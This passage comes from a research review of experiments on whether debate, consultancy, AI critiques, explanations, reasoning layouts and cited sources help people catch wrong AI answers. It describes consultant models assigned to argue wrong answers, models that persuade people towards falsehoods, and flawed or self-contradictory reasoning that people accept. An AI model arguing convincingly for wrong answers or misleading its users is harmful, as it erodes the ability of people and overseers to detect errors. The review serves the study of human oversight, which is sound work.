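The 88% is close to the score of people who can read the story without a time limit, which is at least 89%. Judges were also right more often when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

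Khan and colleagues also tested speakers of varying persuasiveness, with AI models as judges. The judges' verdicts were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. With consultants, greater persuasiveness made the verdicts less accurate. The debate result is encouraging for debate as a training method, since a developer can measure persuasiveness without knowing the right answers.

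### Evidence or argument

One objection to the experiments with hidden texts is that they test how well a debate delivers evidence, not how well people judge arguments. A judge who hasn't read the story lacks facts, and if a debater quotes the line that settles the question, the judge has little left to weigh. The results of Parrish and colleagues fit this objection, since the quotes helped judges but the arguments didn't.

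Many of the judges' mistakes came from weak arguments by the debater with the right answer. In Khan and colleagues' debates, this was the most common reason for a wrong verdict, usually because the debater chose quotes poorly. Michael and colleagues found that the debater with the right answer had failed to make good use of the evidence in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

Michael and colleagues' judges did better after debates than after consultancies, even though they saw less of the story (about 3.5% compared with 5.8%), so the amount of evidence can't explain the difference. An opponent probably helps by bringing out the right evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the consultant to show them the key passage. The judges' own decisions also mattered. In 38% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge missed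 a clear argument from the debater with the right answer, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates in which the judge can verify the evidence. Without genuine quotes from the story, a debater could invent a different plot and the judge could not tell. They expect debates on other subjects to need equivalent evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

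Experiments with hidden texts also can't show whether debate would help the gabapentin patient, who can open the dosing table but may not know how to apply it. In tests by Kenton and colleagues, AI judges gained little from debate when nothing was hidden from them.

### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which judges already had opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about it were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued from reference documents, which it cited, and the judges could ask questions. The judges gave a verdict before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

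Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped both judges with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% but raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%, so debate's advantage over consultancy among sceptics was small and not statistically significant.

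Rahman and colleagues also report results according to whether the consultant was right and whether the judge had agreed with it at the start. Adding these up gives the share of judges who held the consultant's view before and after hearing it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant was right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant was wrong (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

The consultant persuaded roughly as many judges when it was wrong as when it was right, so the two effects cancelled out and average accuracy barely changed. The consultant would have seemed an excellent aid to anyone who looked only at the sessions where it was right. After a debate, by comparison, judges were wrong about 30% of the time.

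Debate also did better than consultancy on the Brier score, which combines accuracy and confidence, with lower scores being better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who answered "50% sure" every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

When GPT-4o judged the debates, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. Giving it a particular human judge's background and beliefs raised this to 78.5% if the debaters also knew those details. Higher accuracy doesn't make GPT-4o a good stand-in for that person, though. Without the details, it agreed with the human verdict on 67.9% of debates, compared with the roughly 58% expected from two judges this accurate whose mistakes were unrelated.

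### Unfamiliar science and technology

The judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues were closer to the position of someone asking a chatbot about a subject they don't know. The researchers analysed the verdicts of 507 people on ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. They hid no text from the judges and gave the debaters no tool for verifying quotes. They also told the judges not to look anything up, so the judges had to rely on what they already knew and what the debaters told them.

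Each question offered a true statement and a false one. One question asked whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question, taking three turns each with at most 100 words a turn. In the debate on supersonic flights, one copy pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

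In the main test, 92 people answered a question before and after reading a debate about it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

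The starting score of 41.3% reflects the experiment's design. Carro and colleagues wanted about half their judges to begin with a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and where necessary they dropped people at random to get that balance. They also wrote the false statements to appeal to people with that belief. The score therefore doesn't show how often the public is wrong about such things.

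It also left plenty of room to improve. If everyone had forgotten their first answer and guessed at random, accuracy would have risen to 50%, accounting for more than half of the gain. The final 57.6% isn't far above chance, and 92 people guessing at random could do that well without much luck. The debate group finished nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but with groups of this size, chance could produce that gap too.

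Better evidence comes from including two other groups, who read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from about 48% to 59%. Debate corrected 58 of them and misled 25. With this many people, a final score of 59% is unlikely to be luck, so debate probably did help, though about four in ten still had the wrong answer.

In the main test, accuracy rose most among people who began with the false general belief, from 20% to 44%, which still left them wrong more often than right. Accuracy among the others rose from 62% to 70%.

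Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes people's wider understanding of a topic. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, which wasn't significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main test. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, which is too wide to tell whether the benefit transfers.

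Domain experts didn't check the statements, so some of the "right" answers may be open to dispute.

### Groups of judges

The highest score in Carro and colleagues' human experiments is 65.3%, up from an initial 45.8%. It comes from weighted voting, in which more confident judges count for more. The researchers sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and used their individual verdicts to calculate what each group would have decided. Because the score reuses those verdicts, it isn't independent evidence for debate.

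Simple majority voting was right 62.5% of the time, close to the 63% expected from three judges who are each right 59% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. Weighting votes by confidence may add a little more, because across the main test and the human discussion groups, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts.

Real discussion of the debate in small groups did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. A patient who discusses her chatbot's answer with friends who know no more about gabapentin than she does may likewise become more confident without becoming better informed.

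Carro and colleagues found that debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be due to chance, and the accuracy of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had much less to gain from debate than the human judges did. This difference in knowledge may explain the contrast between people and models as much as any difference in how they weigh arguments.

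The researchers also gave some AI judges false beliefs and had them deliberate in panels. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion lowered accuracy slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of seven that mixed different models and assigned personalities, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. That fits the theoretical argument that a jury needs members who make different mistakes, although it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the personalities caused the improvement.

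### Rhetoric

Competitive debaters win partly by style, and AI debaters trained to win might learn to do the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each judged one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story they hadn't read. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: dwelling on information the judge had learned early on, logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length. That side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

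The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a margin of error from about 3 to 14 points. Extra length had the largest effect, at 11.1 points, but it also added a supporting reason, so it wasn't purely stylistic. None of the four devices had a significant effect by itself.

The usual effect of such devices may be smaller than 8.6 points, because the researchers kept only debates in which a device had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But a model trained on thousands of human verdicts could find more effective devices.

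Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The researchers attribute this difference to speaking order, but they used only four stories, and the same side always spoke first within each story, so the difference might instead come from two of the stories being harder. Overall, the judges did little better than guessing, even though both debaters had instructions not to invent facts.

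About 30% of people who saw a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had used a device. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the device may have protected them, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been more likely to call it biased. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Telling judges to look for physical evidence first might therefore help and would take little effort, but nobody has yet tested this in these debates.

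### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Debate's advantage over consultancy is remarkably steady, except when GPT-4 did the debating:

| Study | Who argued | Hidden text? | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Yes | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Yes | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 60% | 78% | 88% |
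| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Even a consultant who was wrong half the time raised judges' accuracy by 18 points or more when there was a hidden text, but consultancy did not improve accuracy when there wasn't one. This supports the objection about evidence, because a judge with no information can learn from almost anyone who has to quote genuine passages.

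Consultancy is also an unusually bad form of advice, because the researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Few people would keep using a chatbot that defended wrong answers that often. Michael and colleagues chose this design because it gives both answers an equal chance, as a debate does, and because it represents a worst case of training on human approval, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

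Rahman and colleagues' figures show how much depends on this choice. Their judges ended up agreeing with 84% of right consultants and 63% of wrong ones. If people responded the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would reach the right verdict about 79% of the time, compared with the judges' 70% after debates. Someone who accepted everything this consultant said would be right 90% of the time. Consultancy and debate would do equally well if the consultant were right about 70% of the time.

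But overall accuracy doesn't show how judges do when the consultant is wrong, which is the case this report is about. In those cases, only 37% of the judges reached the right verdict. If debate kept its 70% accuracy on those questions, it would more than halve the number of people misled. A patient with a reliable chatbot might therefore do worse on most days if she staged a debate over every answer, but much better on the day the chatbot gets her dose wrong, and she doesn't know which day that is.

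A fairer comparison lets the adviser choose its own side. In a similar setup with AI judges, Elasky and colleagues never forced a consultant to defend an answer it thought was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) takes a similar approach with people, comparing an adviser that picks its own answer with the same adviser plus some further aid. This is closer to a chatbot user's choice, since she gets the chatbot's answer either way and needs to know whether the aid is worth adding.

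Other research on one-sided persuasion suggests the worst case is still worth studying. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human try to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. In both cases, people followed Claude more often than they followed the humans. Claude made them more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones, much as Rahman and colleagues' consultant did.

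### Critiques written by models

A debate can be reduced to one round of criticism, in which one model writes an answer, another lists possible flaws in it, and a person judges the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries this way. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

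McAleese and colleagues had programmers plant bugs in AI-written code. Their AI critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that weren't there. Setting a critic to report more problems increased both the real bugs it caught and the false ones it reported. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones, so they were filtering out some of its mistakes.

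Those reviewers were programmers, and filtering objections is harder for someone who doesn't know the subject. It also gets harder as answers improve. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half of 100 answers are wrong, it raises 50 objections, and 40 of them are sound. If only 10 are wrong, it raises 26 objections, and 8 are sound. A user who trusts every objection would then reject 18 good answers to avoid 8 bad ones. If she learns to ignore objections instead, the critic no longer helps her.

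That may still be worthwhile for the gabapentin patient, because she doesn't have to decide whether the objection is sound. If a critic says her dose looks too high for her kidneys, she can call a pharmacist about that one point. If it's a false alarm, she has only made an unnecessary phone call.

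## Experiments on showing people explanations and reasoning

Most chatbot users see only an answer and the model's own explanation of it, with no critic to warn them if the answer is wrong. Well before chatbots became common, researchers were testing whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI system, and the early results looked good. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with an AI system that explained its judgments.

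But that system was right 87% of the time by itself, so people could have reached 75% just by agreeing with it more often. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found the same weakness in nearly all the earlier studies they reviewed, so they chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which either highlighted the most relevant words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a test question.

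People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. When people also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

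Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations raised people's accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious errors led people to rely on it less.

They also tried showing people evidence for the two most likely answers when the AI was less confident. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. The AI was still right about 18 of the 25 reviews in its less confident half, so general scepticism would have led people to reject more right answers than wrong ones.

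*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two did alone, and explanations made no significant difference. The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, before models that write long chains of thought.

### Explanations that allow a check

Fok and Weld (2023), who had both worked on the experiment with Bansal, proposed a reason for these results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI system says that a maze has a way out. If it draws the route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. Without the route, a person has to trust the system or solve the maze.

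Highlighted words in a review don't allow this kind of check. The AI might call a review positive and highlight its praise for a film's special effects, although the reviewer goes on to say that the film was terrible. The highlighted words are a believable reason for a wrong verdict. The AI can also give a bad reason for a right verdict, leading the person to reject that verdict.

Even a maze route allows only a partial check. If the route crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where people must find the nearest one. They expect that drawing the route to one exit would not help people much, but drawing the shortest route to each exit would. An argument for a single diagnosis has the same limitation as a route to one exit, because the reader can't compare it with the alternatives.

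Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments and judged that the explanations allowed verification in five. In all five, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. The tasks were solving mazes and answering several kinds of question. In the other 24, including work on an aid for treating sepsis, explanations brought no clear gain of this sort. The researchers classified the explanations after the results had come out, which weakens the evidence that verification matters. They also say that verification is a matter of degree, so classifying an explanation takes some judgment.

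If people can verify answers, even a poor AI system can be useful. Suppose a person gets 80% of problems right on her own, and a system gets 10% right. If she can recognise the system's correct answers, accepts those and solves the other problems herself, she will be right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Fok and Weld argue that accepting a wrong answer is not always overreliance. They would judge reliance by whether the system was likely to do better than the person. This is a fairer way to judge the person's decision, but only the false acceptance rate can show whether an explanation helped people catch errors.

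### The cost of checking

People may skip a check that takes too much effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Fok and Weld cite these maze experiments to support their own theory.

When the task was harder, people who saw explanations used them and followed fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. People followed more wrong answers when the explanations were harder to understand, and fewer when they were paid a bonus for correct answers. They were also willing to give up some money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

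The gabapentin patient might skip checking the division in her paragraph because she is tired, and a shorter or clearer explanation could help. But it wouldn't help her choose between two formulas for kidney function, because she doesn't know how to make that check. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the people judging answers about long texts used all the time they had and still accepted more wrong answers after the model's training, so more effort may not have helped them.

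Longer explanations take more work to check and can be more convincing. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence helped people judge which answers were likely to be right. Zhu and colleagues found no such advantage when AI models judged the answers, which is another reason to test these methods on people.

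### Agreeing with the verdict

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a model's written reasoning. They used 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture, a short description and an AI verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. For each scenario, they prepared one version in which the verdict matched the human annotators' label and one in which it didn't. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

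Each of 800 crowd workers saw one example and said whether its chain of reasoning contained an error. Overall, they reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of the sound chains. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

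| Reasoning | Reported an error, verdict matched label | Reported an error, verdict didn't match | Trust, verdict matched label | Trust, verdict didn't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Trust depended more on the verdict than on the reasoning. People trusted the system more when it contradicted itself but its verdict matched the label (3.10) than when it reasoned soundly but its verdict didn't match (1.97). Trust also correlated with agreement (0.82). But when the verdict matched the label, a contradiction still lowered trust from 4.45 to 3.10.

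When the verdict didn't match the label, people reported more errors in both sound and flawed reasoning. The increase was 23 points for sound chains and 27 points for chains with a contradiction, so people had mainly become more suspicious rather than better at finding flaws. Some of this suspicion was reasonable, because someone who is sure a conclusion is wrong has grounds to doubt the argument for it.

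Readers had the most trouble noticing missing steps, probably because the text contains nothing to point to. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common flaw in reasoning by six AI models, so readers may encounter this flaw more often than any other.

AI checkers had the same difficulty, but clearer instructions helped them. They caught 31% of missing steps when asked to look for errors in general, and 79% when given a description of each type of error. They flagged 20% of sound chains both times. Similar descriptions might help people too.

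People also reported errors more often when the reasoning used hedged wording such as "might" (50.4% of chains) than when it used confident wording such as "definitely" (40.5%), though their trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include chains without errors, since people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed chains. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors whether or not a chain contained any, although the effect was largest for missing steps.

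### Two experiments on format

A better layout might make an explanation easier to check, even if the content stays the same. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, in which 125 undergraduates each checked ten solutions to school arithmetic problems in one of four layouts. The plain layout gave the steps as ordinary text. The three interactive layouts put the problem beside the solution, summarised the key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. One showed the steps one at a time, another as lines of simple code, and the third as a diagram.

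| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them without reading would have scored 90%, higher than any group. The interactive layouts could therefore have raised scores partly by making students more suspicious. Each student saw only one correct solution, so there were about 31 verdicts on correct solutions per layout, too few to measure false alarms well. But suspicion alone wouldn't help students locate the faulty step, and their ability to do so improved by 13 to 19 points, so the interactive layouts probably made the solutions easier to follow.

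The paper's statistics probably contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for verdicts, location and time, which would hardly ever happen with three different measures. Their separate comparisons with plain text do differ from one another, and support the gains in verdicts and location but not the gain in speed.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, seem to have found the opposite, that simpler text works better. They used different prompts to make GPT-5 organise its reasoning in six formats, and showed all six to 50 students. In the error test, each student saw one problem in every format, and some versions contained a planted error.

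| Format | Errors noticed | Faulty step located | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Several solutions and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| General template, then solution | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |
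| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |

The best result for locating errors, 95.5% with plain steps, is 21 out of 22 and leaves out two cases in which the student missed the error completely. Counting every solution with an error, students located it 88% of the time with plain steps, 73% with smaller questions and 50% with a plan. Students noticed errors least often with plain steps, but the rates for all six formats were between 92% and 96%.

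Plain steps also had the lowest false alarm rate, at 7.7%, compared with 20.8% for smaller questions, but that is a difference of three false alarms and could easily be due to chance. The gap in locating errors between plain steps (21 of 22) and a plan (12 of 21) is less likely to be due to chance. But a model that writes a plan and then carries it out may show the same mistake in two places, and a reader who picks the second may still have understood the problem.

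The two experiments' results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it looked on the screen, while Lim and colleagues changed how the model organised the reasoning. The plain format in the later experiment had separate, numbered steps, so it was closer to the earlier experiment's step-at-a-time layout than to ordinary paragraphs. Both results fit the idea that people check a simple argument best when they can see where each step begins and which numbers it uses.

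Neither experiment shows that a better format would help someone who couldn't have solved the problem. The undergraduates in the first could do school arithmetic, so they could check a solution by working out the answer themselves. In the second, students saw the same problem six times and could compare the versions, which may be why they noticed nearly every error. The errors in the second experiment were also all wrong calculations or wrong premises, so it didn't test missing steps. The first included missing steps, but the layouts made no significant difference for any single type of error.

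### Preference and trust ratings

Companies often choose between designs by asking users which they prefer. That method would have favoured the plan format in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, though by only two votes over plain steps. Sixteen students said the plan format made them feel most confident about whether to trust the reasoning, and four said the same of plain steps. Yet when students reading a plan pointed to a faulty step, they were wrong nearly half the time. Not all their opinions were misleading, since they also voted plain steps the easiest format for detecting mistakes.

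Readers usually don't find out about the errors they miss, so those errors can't lower their opinion of a format. In the experiment on moral scenarios, people who missed a planted flaw gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, almost the same as the 3.23 from people who saw sound reasoning. A format that hid flaws better would therefore tend to get higher ratings, even though its users were accepting more bad reasoning.

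People can also like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates plausibility (how coherent an explanation seems) from utility (whether it helps the user achieve a goal). Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school questions with an AI's help. Of those shown explanations written by experts, 63% called the help useful, compared with 45% of those shown only the AI's answer and confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate.

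High ratings are therefore weak evidence for a new tool. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, which draws a model's reasoning as a diagram and marks suspected errors in red. Sixteen users gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors. In a separate test, it flagged 80% of the faulty steps, but only about 31% of the steps it flagged were faulty. Users could inspect the evidence behind each flag, but their ratings don't measure how often they rejected incorrect flags.

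Showing reasoning may also make people feel less need to check elsewhere. Lim and colleagues asked students whether they would verify the reasoning before making a real decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 5 (no). Students averaged 1.84 for a direct answer and between 2.30 and 2.64 for the other formats. Checking less is sensible if reading the steps was itself a good check, but it could harm the patient if it means she doesn't call a pharmacist about a step she can't judge.

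## Experiments on showing people sources

Readers who read the source for an answer can compare the answer with something the model didn't write. An explanation gives them only the model's own account of why the answer is right.

### Links and trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine search queries, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime. One group saw the answers without links, and another saw them with clickable links. Links raised trust by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and the gain was about the same when the researchers had replaced a good link with a bad one.

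Li and Aral replaced only one link per answer, so their experiment doesn't show that an answer with only invented sources would earn as much trust. The new link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Someone who opened a different link would have found nothing wrong. Participants also had little reason to open any links, because they received a fixed payment for rating how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed. They spent about six seconds longer on each answer that had links, which left most of them little time to read the linked pages.

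One of Google's unaltered answers is more worrying. Asked how governments fight inflation, the AI Overview included higher public spending and tax cuts, which fight deflation, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". This was one of only three answers, out of nine, in which links significantly raised trust.

People's trust did change when the page showed them the result of a check. A third group saw the answers with statements highlighted in orange if other web pages contradicted them, and sometimes also in green if they had good references. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours.

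*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people notice bad citations. The researchers had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the links were random web addresses taken from other people's questions. Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones. Random citations therefore scored about 0.13 points higher than no citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

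The two experiments gave people different chances to notice a problem. Ding and colleagues showed the web address when someone moved the mouse over a citation, so a person who had asked about the moon might see that the address was about mortgages. Their participants had also chosen the questions, so they had some idea what a relevant source would look like. In the larger experiment, people would have had to open the one bad link among several good ones to notice the problem.

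But this can explain only part of the difference. People moved the mouse over a citation in only about 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976). If only the people who checked could tell random citations from valid ones, their trust would have had to fall by about 2.7 points to lower the average by 0.27. When people checked random citations, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55, less than a point below the average for all answers with citations. Chance may explain much of the rest. Different people saw the random and valid citations, and the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

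Neither experiment measured false acceptance, because neither had people judge answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong.

### Passages compared with explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowd workers judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements meant to fool one another. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Each of the other four groups also saw either ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation ChatGPT wrote from those passages, both, or two ChatGPT explanations arguing opposite sides.

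Passages and explanations looked equally good overall. People were right 73% of the time with passages and 74% with an explanation, compared with 59% for the claims alone. Explanations were also faster, at about 1 minute per claim instead of 2.5. However, ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims, and the results change when they are split by whether it was right:

| What people saw with the claim | Correct verdicts when ChatGPT was right | Correct verdicts when ChatGPT was wrong |
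|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help, and accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. Many found the explanations convincing because these quoted the passages, even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong. People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave those same facts as its reason.

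Passages avoided this harm, but 54% is barely better than guessing. The ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed to judge 18.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was wrong on 32% of those claims, compared with 20% of the others, and people also made more errors on them. Passages can therefore be inadequate on the same questions that the model gets wrong. If a search misses the dosing table for people with weak kidneys, the gabapentin patient may get a wrong dose and no passage that would correct it.

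Two-sided explanations did about as well as passages when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but when that explanation was right, people lost much of its benefit. One false claim put Joe Torre third for wins among baseball managers. The explanation arguing for the claim repeated that figure, while the one arguing against it correctly put him fifth. A reader without the passages couldn't tell which figure ChatGPT had made up. Khan and colleagues warned of this problem and had software verify the quotes in their debates.

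Adding an explanation to the passages didn't help people when ChatGPT was wrong. People who saw both judged 43% of these claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages, although those who saw both spent slightly longer on each claim. Each group gave only about 70 verdicts on claims ChatGPT got wrong, so the gap is about eight verdicts and could be due to chance.

### Links beside an answer

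Most chatbots supply links and leave the reader to find the relevant passage. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such links with 308 people and hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, half of them wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

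| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both kinds of answer. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but people with links alone correctly judged whether an answer was right only 52.6% of the time.

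Links seem to have helped even though people opened at least one in only 22% to 28% of cases. If links worked only when opened, people who opened them must have accepted wrong answers about 36 percentage points less often to produce the overall ten-point drop. Links may also have made people who didn't open them think harder. If links had only made answers look more credible, people would have accepted more wrong answers. Links added about 30 seconds to the time people spent on wrong answers and about 11 seconds on right ones, which suggests that some people found a conflict and looked into it.

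Explanations did little to help people tell which answers were wrong. On a seven-point scale, people rated the justification at 5.52 for right answers with explanations and 5.51 for wrong ones. With links alone, the ratings were 4.45 and 3.90. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong, 65% of people who saw only the answer wanted to ask one, compared with 47% of those who had links and 28% of those who had an explanation.

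Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Three examples are too few to rule out other differences between the questions as the cause, but the result matches what participants told Si and colleagues.

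Links may help less in everyday use. Kim and colleagues found that all of their links were real and relevant and the linked pages were mostly accurate, but audits of real products have found many citations that don't support the answer.

### The full text, three passages or an explanation

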